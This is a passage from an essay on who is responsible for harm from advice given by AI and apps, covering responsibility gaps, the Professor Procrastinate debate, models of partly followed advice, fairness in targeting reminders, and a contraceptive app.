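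The argument is strongest when the blame is for a specific, surprising output. If the running coach has given sensible advice to a million beginners but tells Ruth alone to run 40 kilometres, the company's employees may have done nothing that deserves blame. But if the company knows that its model sometimes recommends dangerous distances, it can set a maximum distance even though it can't predict when the model will do so. If it releases the coach without that limit, it is responsible for that decision.

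A second reply is that people often answer for harm they neither caused nor foresaw. The law makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work and owners liable for bites by their dangerous dogs. Honoré explains this as responsibility for bearing a risk, which may add to or replace the responsibility of whoever did the harm. Society could assign the risk of a model's strange advice to the company that profits from it, and the company would then have to compensate Ruth even if nobody was at fault. This closes the responsibility gap for compensation but not for blame, which Matthias's defenders may think is the part that matters.

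Responsibility was also scattered among many people before AI. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this "the problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result. He advises looking at narrower outcomes. Even if nobody is responsible for an oil spill as a whole, someone may be responsible for skipping a usual safety precaution. Executives should not be excused because they did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake if any competent person would expect that kind of mistake.

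Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed what individuals did wrong. He therefore proposes *prospective design responsibility*, which means investigating a failure and then appointing particular people to monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect this, it will be clear who is to blame for the next failure. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to judge individuals, because its readers could not learn which offices needed to change. He notes that his remedy involves more people, but with better-defined duties. For the running coach, it could mean giving one named person the authority to withdraw a plan and the duty to do so when reports of injuries come in. The model would be no more predictable, but someone would be responsible for watching for unexpected results.

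### What it could mean to call software responsible

People sometimes say that the software itself is responsible. They may mean only that it caused the injury, as a worn brake may be responsible for a crash. The brake is not accountable for the crash, and calling it responsible in this sense does not reduce the responsibility of the people who made the car.

A legislature could go further and give software legal personality. Honoré notes that modern law attaches responsibility only to human beings and to "juristic persons" such as companies and states, so there is precedent for holding something other than a human liable. A software running coach with legal personality and an insurance policy could pay for Ruth's treatment. But its makers would have an incentive to give it as little money as possible, and its legal status would not settle whether it deserved blame.

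Blame seems to require an agent that can understand what it did wrong and answer for it. Bertina and Shakeri deny that language models could qualify, partly because the underlying model processes each request afresh and has no life story. Its apparent memory comes from databases and logs around it. This reason is fairly weak, because engineers can add memory and a person with severe amnesia can still do wrong. A better reason for doubt is that a coach's fluent apology to Ruth may have no bearing on whether the next beginner gets the same plan. If a system could recognise its mistake, explain it and reliably change its own practice, it would be more natural to say that it had answered for something. Even then, its developers would still bear some responsibility, as an employer does when an employee is at fault.

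### How people divide responsibility

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), a psychology paper, uses a theory about the stages of action to predict how people assign responsibility. In the theory, a person first deliberates, then forms an intention and then carries it out. When different people handle different stages, the theory predicts that observers will assign more responsibility to the one who decides, because the decision ends the deliberation. If so, most people would hold Ruth, who both decided to run and ran, more responsible than her adviser, though they could still assign a good deal of responsibility to the adviser.

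Whether the adviser is human appears to matter. In an experiment on hypothetical medical and financial decisions, participants could consult either a human or an algorithm, and some saw a disclaimer of responsibility. They regarded the human as more responsible than the algorithm, and the disclaimer changed their view of the human more than their view of the algorithm. The more responsibility they thought the human would bear, the more this affected their choice of adviser. People seem to want an adviser partly to share the blame, and an algorithm is less useful for that.

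People do not treat AI as an ordinary tool. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared judgements about a driver whose car had a warning system. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they described both systems as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident after the warning than blame when the driver failed to.

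That last finding is a problem for anyone using such judgements as a guide, because the warning was equally good in both cases and only the driver's response differed. If people judge advice apps in the same way, users who get fit will praise a sound exercise plan and those who do not will put little blame on it, which gives its developers a reason to care more about success stories than about the plan's quality. The experiments show how people are likely to assign responsibility when something goes wrong, which a company should know before it relies on a disclaimer, but they do not show that this division is fair. A participant who blames "the AI" may also mean the company behind it.

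### Bad advice that nobody follows

An adviser can breach some legal duties even if the user ignores the advice, because those duties attach to the recommendation itself. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made". British rules require a firm that makes a personal recommendation to take care that it is suitable for the client. A firm that advises a client to put her entire pension into one company's shares can therefore breach its duty before she decides anything, and a regulator can penalise the firm even if she ignores the advice.

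A client who seeks compensation for negligence, by contrast, generally has to show that she relied on the advice and lost money as a result. Under section 138D of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a private person can also sue a firm for breaking many of the regulator's rules, but only if she suffered a loss because of it.

A person can be liable for a false statement even if the listener did not rely on it alone. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a clergyman lent money to a company whose prospectus falsely claimed that it would use the loan to develop the business. He also mistakenly assumed that the loan was secured. He still won his claim for deceit against the directors, although he had chosen freely to lend and had made his own mistake, because the false statement did not need to be the only reason for his decision.

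Medicine has a similar division. In *Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt explains that American doctors have duties of competence and loyalty, which licensing and professional discipline support. Doctors are also liable for malpractice when substandard advice causes harm. Software can fit this framework poorly. The makers of Dr. A.I., a health service available through Amazon's voice assistant, said that it was not a doctor and did not give medical advice. Haupt expected people to consult it about medical problems anyway, and left open whether a spoken exchange changes how much users rely on the answer.

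These rules separate the two senses of responsibility that the exercise app's developers might prefer to merge. If all 100 users ignore the strict plan with its dangerous first week, nobody gets hurt, so the developers have no injury to answer for. But they have still failed in their task towards every user, just as they would have if all 100 had started running. Likewise, in Wiland's example of the uncommitted robbery, Homer did something wrong in ordering it even though there is no robbery to blame him for.

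The failure also means that the developers have to correct the plan and warn all 100 users, including those who have shown no interest in it. Some users may have paid for a competent plan, and Honoré points out that a person can be liable for breaking a contract without causing any tangible harm. Others may come back to the plan later, as some players of the kitchen game did with a tip they had first dismissed.

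## Whether advice should allow for what the user will actually do

A user who ignores the strict plan loses only the chance to get fit, but one who follows only parts of it may end up worse off than if she had never started. Developers with records of earlier users can predict this. But Ruth is free to complete the plan, and it seems disrespectful to advise her on the assumption that she won't. Philosophers have argued for decades about the closely related question of whether people should allow for their own predictable failings when they decide what to do.

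### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known example comes from a 1986 article by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who adapted an earlier case of Holly Smith's. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a friend's new book. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, describes the friend as a clear thinker but a murky writer, so Procrastinate's review would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and the worst would be for him to accept and write nothing, because then there would be no review at all. Procrastinate knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, although nothing forces him to delay because his procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion.

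*Actualists* think he should decline. They judge each option by what would actually happen if he took it, and if he accepted, the review would not get written. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he is able to complete.

The main objection to possibilism is that people who act on it can knowingly bring about the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version of the case in which a student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. The student would get a first-rate job offer with Procrastinate's comments, a second-rate one with somebody else's, and none if Procrastinate agrees to comment and then does nothing. Possibilists have to say that Procrastinate ought to agree, even though the student will then get no offer. Their view looks even odder when only a person's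 own interests are at stake, as is usually the case with an exercise app. Baker remarks that someone who often overeats should not keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it there and controlling himself would be better still.

Actualists face the opposite complaint, that they let people escape an obligation merely by being disposed to neglect it. Baker describes Sarah, in the control room of a power plant during an emergency. If she holds down a lever for a short time, she will save everyone. There is a spider on the lever, which she could bear, but she would give up and run, and everyone would die. If she presses the alarm and leaves at once, half the people in the plant will survive. Actualists have to say that she ought to press the alarm. Baker replies that Sarah cannot justify letting half her colleagues die on the grounds that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

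Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, thought that Procrastinate ought to say no because he would not write the review if he said yes. But they also thought that he ought to say yes and then write it. He cannot do both, but in a passage reproduced in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought, because if he did say yes and write the review, the reason for saying no would no longer exist. On their view, the two instructions answer different questions, one about whether to accept and the other about which whole course of action to take.

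In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman (2016) propose that a predicted failing should affect what a person ought to do only if nothing they could intend now would prevent it. If Procrastinate could make a resolution this morning that would lead him to write the review, he ought to make it and accept. If any such resolution would fade before the book arrived, he ought to decline. Resolutions may often fade. In the follow-up to the kitchen game, players' intentions to use the tip predicted only weakly whether they used it.

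### The adviser's decision and the professor's

Suppose Procrastinate asks a colleague whether to accept. She knows that he will not write the review, whatever she says. It seems obvious that she should tell him to decline. Some actualists argue that if this is the right advice, declining must be what he ought to do.

Douglas Portmore rejects that inference in the manuscript of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, which Richard Chappell quotes and criticises in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009). Portmore argues that what we ought to do depends on the best that *we* can do, while what Procrastinate ought to do depends on the best that *he* can do. Procrastinate can write the review, but his colleague cannot make him write it, so the best she can achieve is that he declines. She has to take his future idleness as given. "Decline" can therefore be the right thing for her to say even if he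 ought to accept.

Chappell thinks advice is a poor test of what someone ought to do, because an adviser may have reason to say something false if it would lead to a better result. He asks us to imagine instead a well-meaning spectator who knows Procrastinate's flaws and watches him agree to review the book. She would be exasperated, which suggests to Chappell that accepting is a bad decision and not merely something bad to recommend. Chappell also denies that Procrastinate controls, when he decides, whether he will write the review. Procrastinate will control that later, when the book is on his desk, but for now he can only accept or decline.

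Neither doubts that the colleague should steer him towards declining, and some possibilists agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Erik Carlson and Fred Feldman defend possibilism by separating what an adviser should say from what the other person should do. Feldman accepts that the best advice may then be false. His example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

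The developers of an exercise app are in the colleague's position. They don't decide whether Ruth runs on a wet Thursday, so they can base their advice partly on an estimate of whether she will. They can't treat their own failings in the same way. Suppose the strict plan would be safe only if a physiotherapist checked it every month, and the developers offer the easy plan because they expect never to arrange the checks. They would be making the same excuse as Sarah, and they should arrange the checks instead.

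The comparison with weather is limited because the app's recommendation may affect Ruth's running, whereas a forecast does not affect the rain. If a weekly phone call from Procrastinate's colleague would get him to write the review, her best option is to tell him to accept and then call him each week. She can treat his failing as fixed only after she has considered what she could do about it. Developers have more trouble seeing what they could change, because their own advice shapes their records. If they offer people like Ruth only the easy plan, their data will keep showing that such people run twice a week.

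### Whether such advice excuses the user

A user might take softened advice as permission. If the colleague tells Procrastinate "you ought to decline", she seems to accept that his laziness determines what he ought to do. He can then decline with a clear conscience, although his friend loses the best review the book could have had.

But an adviser can recommend the less harmful option without approving of the failing that makes it necessary. Telling a heavy drinker to leave the car at home does not endorse the drinking. Baker discusses a tennis player, Bob, who has just lost a match. If Bob goes to the net to shake hands, he will attack his opponent, although he is free not to attack. Clearly, a friend in the stands should tell him to walk away. Baker thinks the opponent could still rightly be annoyed by Bob's rudeness, so Bob can follow the right advice and remain open to criticism. The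 worry about excuses is also weaker for an exercise app, because Ruth wrongs nobody by running twice a week instead of five times.

Allowing for a user's failings can make advice more demanding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy could play video games tonight and still give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will give it only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists have to permit the games, since playing them is compatible with the best thing Andy could do, whereas actualists tell him to read. Similarly, an app might advise a user who always gives up when training alone to join a running club, though someone with perfect willpower wouldn't need one.

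### Conditional advice

The colleague could instead say "accept only if you will write it". Possibilists similarly hold that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it. Actualists can agree that he should decline if he won't write it. The advice does not excuse him, because it includes the better course, and it does not require the colleague to say anything false.

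Such advice can include more than one fallback. The philosopher Michael McKinsey ranks obligations in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with the example of Ben, who has three buttons that would kill one, two and three people respectively. Ben's primary obligation is to press nothing. If he is going to press the third button anyway, he also has a secondary obligation to press only the first, and a tertiary one to press only the second. A training plan could have the same form, with five runs a week as the first choice, three as the next and a daily walk for anyone who will not run.

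Conditional advice leaves the prediction to the user, who may be bad at it. Suppose a finished review is worth 10 points, declining is worth 6 and no review is worth nothing. Accepting then has the higher expected value only if Procrastinate is more than 60% likely to write the review. If he thinks the chance is 80% but has written only three of the last ten reviews he promised, he will conclude that he meets the condition and accept. At his actual rate of 30%, accepting has an expected value of 3 points, compared with 6 for declining.

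The colleague can reduce this problem by tying the condition to something he can check, such as whether he has next week free and can start on Monday. An app could recommend the strict plan only to people who have run at least three times a week for the past month. It could also add an instruction for later, such as to repeat any week in which the user misses two runs. But a user who has missed two runs may well ignore that advice too.

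### A model of partly followed advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take the adviser's side of this problem and treat it mathematically. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions and has a habit, meaning a settled way of acting in each situation. An algorithm recommends something else. At each decision, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ (the Greek letter theta) and otherwise acts from habit. The policy carried out is therefore a mixture of the two:

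policy carried out = θ × recommendation + (1 − θ) × habit

The person always follows the advice when θ is 1 and never follows it when θ is 0. The model does not include people's reasons for departing from advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best recommendation is the same whether the departures are random or as damaging as possible within the limit that θ sets.

Their worked example has two decisions. The first is between a familiar path and a new one, such as a treatment a doctor does not usually prescribe. The familiar path leads to a good state, which earns 1 point in every later period. The new path earns an extra 0.1 points on the way and leads to the same good state if the person also makes the right choice at the second decision. But the person habitually makes the wrong choice there, which leads to a bad state that loses 1 point in every later period. This habit did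 no harm before, because the familiar path never leads to the second decision.

The example also has a discount factor of 0.5, so points in each period count half as much as points in the period before. With that discount, the habit returns 0.5 and the recommendation returns 0.55 if fully followed. Someone who takes the new path and then falls back on habit gets −0.45. The table shows what happens if the person follows each recommendation with 90% probability.

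| What the person does | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the familiar path | 10% | 0.5 |
| Takes the new path and makes the right second choice | 81% | 0.55 |
| Takes the new path and makes the wrong second choice | 9% | −0.45 |

Multiplying each return by its probability and adding the results gives 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 the person would have got with no advice. The general formula for this example is:

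return = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The recommendation beats the habit only when adherence is above 95%. At 50% adherence, the return falls to 0.275, about half of what the habit alone would bring. The paper has a separate formula for the adherence level at which the best recommendation changes. It gives 90% here, which does not match, since the return at 90% is still below that of the habit.

In this example, 90% adherence at each step makes the advice worse than none. Suppose instead that 90% of people follow both recommendations and the other 10% follow neither. Nobody then takes the new path and makes the wrong second choice, and the average return is 0.545, nearly as good as if everyone complied. A developer who records only "90% compliance" cannot tell which of these situations users are in.

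### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can lead to arbitrarily large losses. For any level of adherence between 0 and 100% and any size of loss, there is a problem in which the advice that would be best if fully followed does worse than the user's habit by at least that amount.

The same example shows why. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distant future counts for much more, and the habit has a return of about 98. Following the advice perfectly adds only about 0.1, because the bonus on the new path comes once. Following it with 99% probability at each decision loses about 1.8, because the bad state keeps taking away points indefinitely. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss grows without limit.

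This worst-case result does not mean that most advice is so fragile. In a simulation with made-up probabilities, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet modelled a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. Higher drug doses score lower because they are more invasive. The best policy under perfect adherence is a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. Recommending that policy regardless of adherence loses up to 6.52% of the best achievable return if people always use a low dose when they don't follow the advice. The loss is at most 0.97% if they use a medium dose instead, and close to zero if they use a high one. The loss from ignoring adherence therefore depends heavily on what people do when they don't follow the advice.

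Departures from the advice can also improve the result. If the habitual choice at the second decision led to a state earning 3 points per period instead of losing 1, half-following the advice would bring 0.775, more than either the habit or the advice alone. The drivers in Nottingham who ignored Google's detour but used its other directions were in a similar position. A departure can help only if the advice was not the best possible.

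An adviser who allows for adherence avoids the losses, at least in the model. Advice chosen for the right level of θ never does worse than the user's habit, because the adviser can always recommend the habit itself. An adviser who is uncertain about θ can get the best guaranteed result by choosing the advice suited to its lowest plausible level. Real developers would find that level harder to estimate than the model suggests, because a user's behaviour doesn't show whether she followed the advice when it matches her habit, and her trust in the advice may change over time.

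### Harmless and dangerous half-measures

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that partial adherence does not change the best recommendation when each decision brings its own reward and has no effect on later ones. An app that suggests a healthy lunch each day roughly fits this case. A user who follows it on Monday and eats chips on Tuesday still gets Monday's benefit, and Monday's lunch does not make Tuesday's chips more harmful.

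That result assumes people are equally likely to follow whatever the app recommends. If they would follow a modest suggestion more often than an ambitious one, there is again a trade-off between better advice and advice that more people follow, even for a single lunch. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to allow for this by making adherence depend on the action recommended.

Following only part of the advice is dangerous when one step is safe only if the user also takes another. If a person with diabetes injects insulin for a meal and then skips the meal, their blood sugar can fall dangerously low. Skipping both the injection and the meal would have been safer.

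Cohen and Timmerman imagine a medical case with the same feature. A patient called Sid will die at once unless he gets two doses of the same drug. One drug would cure him completely, and the other would cure him partially, so that he lives half as long. In their case the danger comes from a sadistic doctor, but suppose Sid injects himself at home. The complete cure would give him 40 more years and the partial cure 20, and he is certain to take both doses of the partial cure. If there is a 40% chance that he takes both doses of the complete cure, it gives him 16 years on average, so the partial cure is the better recommendation. The complete cure gives more years on average only if that chance is above 50%, and a cautious doctor might want it to be much higher.

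Following only part of an exercise plan can help or harm someone. If a strict plan's five weekly runs are all short and gentle, someone who does three of them gets part of the benefit and comes to no harm. But suppose the Sunday run gets five minutes longer each week, and the weekday runs prepare people for it. Ruth is busy at work and runs only on Sundays. In the sixth week she attempts half an hour, having done five runs in the previous five weeks instead of 25, and hurts her knee, which she would not have done if she had ignored the plan.

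Developers can look for this danger by checking, at each point in a plan, whether a user who stops or skips a step there would end up worse off than if she had never started. Where she would, they may be able to change the plan to prevent it, for instance by having the app base the length of each Sunday run on the number of runs she has recorded that week. This protects Ruth without making the plan any easier for someone who does all five sessions.

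### What remains of the strong conclusion

The strong conclusion was that whether users are likely to follow advice is irrelevant to what developers should recommend, because developers do not control what users do. Portmore's distinction suggests that this lack of control supports the opposite conclusion. If the colleague could make Procrastinate write the review, she could disregard his laziness and tell him to accept. Since she cannot make him write it, she has to allow for his laziness in her advice.

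Even a committed user may intend to complete the strict plan and still miss a third of the runs. If that would injure her, the developers have a reason to give her a different plan for her own sake, without adding up benefits across users. The strict plan is then harder to defend by saying that she would otherwise get a worse plan because of what other people would do.

The narrower version of the strong conclusion, which relied on a promise of the plan most likely to work for people who stick to it, therefore needs another condition. Developers can keep this promise without considering adherence when missing a session only reduces the benefit. When missing sessions can cause harm, they must also make the plan safe to follow imperfectly, or have good evidence that the people who start it will adhere closely enough. Users can tell from the words "if you stick to it" that the benefit depends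 on completing the plan, but not that doing half of it could hurt them.

A low adoption rate does not by itself raise this problem, because people who never start the strict plan cannot injure themselves by half-following it. Before recommending the plan, developers need to find out what happens to people who start it and then miss sessions. Efficacy figures that cover only people who completed the plan leave this group out.

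## Doing the most good across all users

Developers who have figures for everyone who receives a plan, including people who drop out or never start, can work out how much good it does altogether. On the population view, they should offer whichever plan does the most. For the exercise app this took one multiplication, because nobody who ignored its advice got fit. Often some people would manage without the advice, and the calculation has to include them:

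value per user = adoption rate × average benefit to followers + (1 − adoption rate) × benefit without the advice

The success rate among people who ignore the app can decide which plan does more good. Suppose 10% of them get fit anyway, by cycling to work or playing football. Among 100 users, the strict plan then leads to 24 successes, 16 among its 20 followers and 8 among the other 80. The easy plan leads to 22, with 18 among its 60 followers and 4 among the other 40. The strict plan produces more successes whenever more than 5% of non-followers succeed, so developers who know only how their followers fare cannot apply the population view.

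The formula leaves out any benefit to people who consider the advice and reject it. It also leaves out effects on third parties, which matter little for a running plan but a great deal for advice about masks.

### What a missed goal is worth

At the odds that Dove and colleagues gave participants in 2020, goal-directed advice led to slightly more full successes, but counting partial benefits can reverse that ranking. Let a full success count as 1 and a follower's near miss as *b*, and suppose that people who follow neither kind of advice have their 1% chance of success and otherwise gain nothing. With the wide-gap odds, the values per user are:

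goal-directed: 0.15 × (0.9 + 0.1*b*) + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.1435 + 0.015*b*

adoption-directed: 0.9 × (0.15 + 0.85*b*) + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.136 + 0.765*b*

The same calculation for the narrow gap gives 0.2755 + 0.18*b* for goal-directed advice and 0.274 + 0.33*b* for adoption-directed advice. In both versions, adoption-directed advice does more good once *b* exceeds 0.01.

| Value of a near miss (*b*) | Wide gap, goal-directed | Wide gap, adoption-directed | Narrow gap, goal-directed | Narrow gap, adoption-directed |
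|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1435 | 0.1360 | 0.2755 | 0.2740 |
| 0.01 | 0.1437 | 0.1437 | 0.2773 | 0.2773 |
| 0.3 | 0.1480 | 0.3655 | 0.3295 | 0.3730 |

The threshold is the same because both kinds of advice produce equally many successful followers. Adoption-directed advice adds only followers who miss the goal. Each of them gets *b* but gives up the 1% chance they would have had without the advice, which is a good exchange if *b* is more than 0.01.

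A runner who hoped to finish in under 26 minutes and takes 27 has surely gained more than a hundredth of what she wanted. Anyone who cared only about total benefit and gave near misses even a little weight should therefore have chosen adoption-directed advice in the running, investment and health scenarios, but most participants did not. They may have cared more about committed users, or counted only full successes because they saw odds only for those.

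The threshold rises if people do fairly well without advice. A runner who ignores the app, for example, might train by herself and finish in 28 minutes. The value of a near miss, *b*, has to exceed the average value of going without advice. The calculation also assumes that a near miss is worth the same under either plan. In the narrow-gap version, goal-directed advice would still do more good if falling short of the demanding plan were worth about twice as much as falling short of the easier one.

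None of this applies to a driver with a flight to catch, for whom *b* is zero. In that case, the population view could support recommending the more popular route only if doing so meant more drivers caught their flights. At the odds in the experiment, slightly fewer would, so recommending it has no wider benefit to weigh against the interests of a driver willing to take the longer road.

### Before anyone knows who will follow

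Suppose the app has 100 new users and no information that distinguishes them. As far as anyone can tell, each has the same chances as Ruth, 16% with the strict plan and 18% with the easy one. The easy plan offers better prospects to every user, including those who will turn out to be committed, and a user who knew no more than the developers would choose it for purely selfish reasons. Choosing it therefore doesn't trade the prospects of the few for those of the many, as it may seem to.

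When users are indistinguishable, the average result across the group is also each member's expected result. The advice with the best total result therefore also gives each user the best expected result, and their interests do not conflict while they remain indistinguishable.

Ruth might object that following the plan is her choice, not a matter of chance, so if she has firmly decided to run five times a week, she has no reason to accept that her own chance of following the strict plan is 20%. But wanting a demanding plan is weak evidence that someone will follow it. At the experiment's wide-gap odds, most people who want the goal-directed advice will ignore it.

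A little more evidence about a user can end the agreement. Of the 100 users, 20 are committed, 40 would follow only the easy plan and 40 would follow neither. Suppose the developers learn something that makes one user more likely to be committed, with the remaining probability still split evenly between the other two groups. Once her chance of being committed passes about 23%, she is more likely to get fit with the strict plan. At 25%, for example, she has a 20% chance of getting fit with the strict plan and just under 19% with the easy one. The developers might learn that much by asking her how often she ran last month.

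When everyone knows which group they belong to, the conflict is clear, because committed users do better with the strict plan, while the others who follow the easy plan succeed only with that one.

While developers don't know which users are committed, they can fairly choose a plan by imagining what users would have accepted before knowing this about themselves. But that gives developers little reason to avoid finding out when they could ask one question. A defender of the easy plan could argue that committed users would have agreed to it beforehand, much as people buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Unlike people who buy insurance, though, the app's users haven't actually agreed to anything, and some of them knew from the start that they would do all five sessions.

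### Responsiveness and efficacy

Developers who can tell users apart also have to decide whom to encourage. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, models a planner who can recommend a treatment but cannot make anyone take it. The expected gain from a recommendation is the product of two quantities:

gain = responsiveness × efficacy

Responsiveness is how much more likely someone is to take the treatment if it is recommended than if it is not. Suppose a weekly message would raise Ruth's chance of following the strict plan from 5% to 20%. Her responsiveness is 15 percentage points, and with an efficacy of 80% the message adds 12 points to her chance of getting fit. A keen runner whose chance of following rises from 88% to 90% gains only 1.6 points. If the app can offer only a limited number of phone calls from a coach, it does more good by calling Ruth, even though the keen runner is far more likely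 to follow the advice.

The product can hide an injustice. A group may have a low score because the treatment works less well for its members, or because they are less likely to take it when encouraged. Zhou points out that these causes call for different responses. If a medicine works badly in one group, researchers should look again at the science. If it works but people can't get to the pharmacy, they need practical help.

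For this reason she measures fairness mainly by the difference between groups in how many people receive the treatment. A planner who sent reminders to equal shares of two groups would look fair if we counted only recommendations, even if most people in one group could not act on them and so missed the treatment that would help them.

Zhou applies the model to a trial of text-message reminders in San Francisco. Households that receive food assistance through the federal programme SNAP must complete an interview each year or lose their benefits, even if they still qualify. Clients could opt in to a reminder. In her analysis, the reminder is the recommendation, the interview is the treatment, and the outcome is the benefits a household receives the following year.

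She then examined who would get reminders if the programme sent them where the expected gain was largest. Among the people selected, white and nonwhite clients stood to gain similar amounts from the interview, but white clients responded more to the reminder. The clients who would benefit most from the interview were also less reliably the most responsive among nonwhite clients, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.68 for white clients. Zhou suggests that language barriers may be one reason. The estimated effects of the reminder on attendance were fairly weak, and separating benefit from responsiveness depends on having measured whatever makes people more likely both to attend and to benefit.

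With a limited budget, maximising the total benefit means favouring people who are easy to persuade, who may well be those with flexible jobs and good English. This is awkward for the population view, whose appeal comes largely from concern for people whom demanding advice does not help.

Correcting the bias may reduce the total benefit only slightly. In an example Zhou constructs, two groups benefit equally from a treatment but differ in something like postcode, which affects only how easily people can get the treatment. Ignoring that information when deciding whom to encourage reduces the gap between the groups from 0.123 to 0.009 and lowers the total benefit by 1.4%. Because the example is invented, it shows only that such a small loss is possible.

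Treatment received is a good measure of fairness for food assistance, because nearly every eligible household wants to keep its benefits. It suits an exercise app less well. If older users follow the strict plan less often because they would rather swim, nobody has wronged them, but if the reason is that the app's text is too small to read, the developers should fix the text. They could not tell which reason applies from the adoption rates alone.

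### The committed user's complaint

The developers know that Hannah is one of the 20 committed users, but they give everyone the easy plan because it does more good overall. She can complain that her chance of getting fit is 30% instead of 80% because other people would not make the effort. One participant in the 2020 experiment, choosing a route as a user, had a similar attitude: "I don't need to feel validated by others' choices."

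Hannah's complaint differs from that of a patient who misses out on a scarce drug. If a hospital has one dose, giving it to that patient means somebody else goes without, but showing Hannah the strict plan would take nothing from anyone. She loses only because the developers show everybody the same plan, so her complaint is strongest if they could easily have shown different users different plans.

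Suppose for now that they can't. An aggregationist would reply that the easy plan leads to ten fewer successes among committed users and twelve more among other people, and that a success is worth the same whoever has it. The developers have counted Hannah's interests equally with everyone else's, and the others gain more than the committed users lose.

People who distrust such sums prefer to compare individuals one at a time. Hannah loses 50 percentage points if the app shows the easy plan, while someone who would follow only that plan loses 30 if it shows the strict one. Hannah's complaint is larger, so on this approach the app should show the strict plan. But the same reasoning would favour her even if the easy plan helped 40,000 other people instead of 40, which is hard to accept.

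Comparing individuals does not always favour the committed user either. The wide-gap odds from the experiment give an example, assuming that a near miss is worth half a full success and that committed users would follow either kind of advice. Switching from goal-directed to adoption-directed advice loses a committed user 0.375 of a success, but gains 0.565 for someone who would follow only the adoption-directed advice. With these odds, the second person has more at stake whenever a near miss is worth more than about 0.38 of a full success.

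A different reply gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Users who would follow only the easy plan may be less fit and have less free time, like the nurse who works nights. Even a slight extra weight can matter when the totals are close. If 23 users rather than 20 would follow the strict plan, it produces 18.4 successes, compared with 18 for the easy plan. About 11 of the easy plan's successes go to people who would not follow the strict plan, and counting each of these as worth 5% more than a committed user's success gives the easy plan the higher total again.

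But commitment is a poor guide to who is worse off. Hannah may be willing to run five times a week because her doctor has just told her she is close to developing diabetes, while someone who prefers the easy plan may be healthy and just curious. Giving priority to the worse off would then strengthen Hannah's complaint. Developers who appeal to this priority need to know something about their users' health and circumstances, as well as which plan they would follow.

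The most promising reply is to give different users different plans. If the app gave the strict plan to the 20 committed users and the easy plan to everyone else, 16 of the first group and 12 of the second would succeed. That total of 28 is far more than either plan would achieve if everyone received it, and Hannah would have no complaint.

Dove and colleagues suggest something similar for doctors who prescribe health apps. Patients who are likely to struggle could get adoption-directed advice, while those more likely to complete a harder programme could get goal-directed advice. They also describe an app that begins with data from earlier users and relies increasingly on how the current user responds. Hannah might start with two runs a week, complete them all for three weeks and then receive the strict plan, so she would get it three weeks late rather than miss it altogether.

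Predictions will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the app recognises 15 of the 20 committed users and mistakenly gives the strict plan to 10 of the 40 who would follow only the easy one. It still produces 22.5 successes, more than if it gave everyone the same plan. But the five committed users it missed have a stronger complaint than before, because others like them are getting the better plan. Their complaint is stronger still if the app missed them because they are over 60 or live in a poor area.

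Personalised advice also requires better data than a count of successes. Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2024), in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime Estimation in the Presence of Nonadherence*, discuss treatments that doctors adjust over time. Doctors can't control whether patients take what they prescribe, so researchers often estimate the effect of *prescribing* a treatment. That estimate applies to other patients only if they take the treatment about as often as those in the study did. Looking only at patients who took it doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the rest in other ways. Spicker and colleagues instead model adherence separately from the treatment's own effect, so a doctor can weigh both for each patient.

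Developers who know the adoption rate and the success rate among followers separately can also judge whether it is worth trying to change the adoption rate. Suppose a weekly phone call would persuade five more users in every 100 to follow whichever plan they received, and the plans worked as well for them as for the others. The strict plan would then produce 20 successes and the easy plan 19.5, reversing the ranking that developers got by treating the number of followers as fixed.

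### A contraceptive app in ordinary use

The Swedish app Natural Cycles uses a woman's daily temperature and the dates of her periods to estimate which days she is likely to be fertile. It works as a contraceptive only if she avoids unprotected sex on those days. The app was already on sale in Europe when the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in August 2018. According to *FDA Approves First Contraceptive Mobile App* (Mulero, 2018), the agency considered studies of 15,570 women, which found failure rates of 1.8% in perfect use (always following the method) and 6.5% in typical use (which includes lapses).

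Sweden's regulator was already investigating the app. Digital Health's *Swedish authorities complete assessment of Natural Cycles app* (2018) describes how a Stockholm hospital had found that 37 of the 668 women who sought an abortion there between September and December 2017 were relying on it. The number caused alarm, but by itself it could not show that the app was failing, because any widely used contraceptive will have some users among the women in an abortion clinic. The hospital's figures also did not include the women for whom the app had worked.

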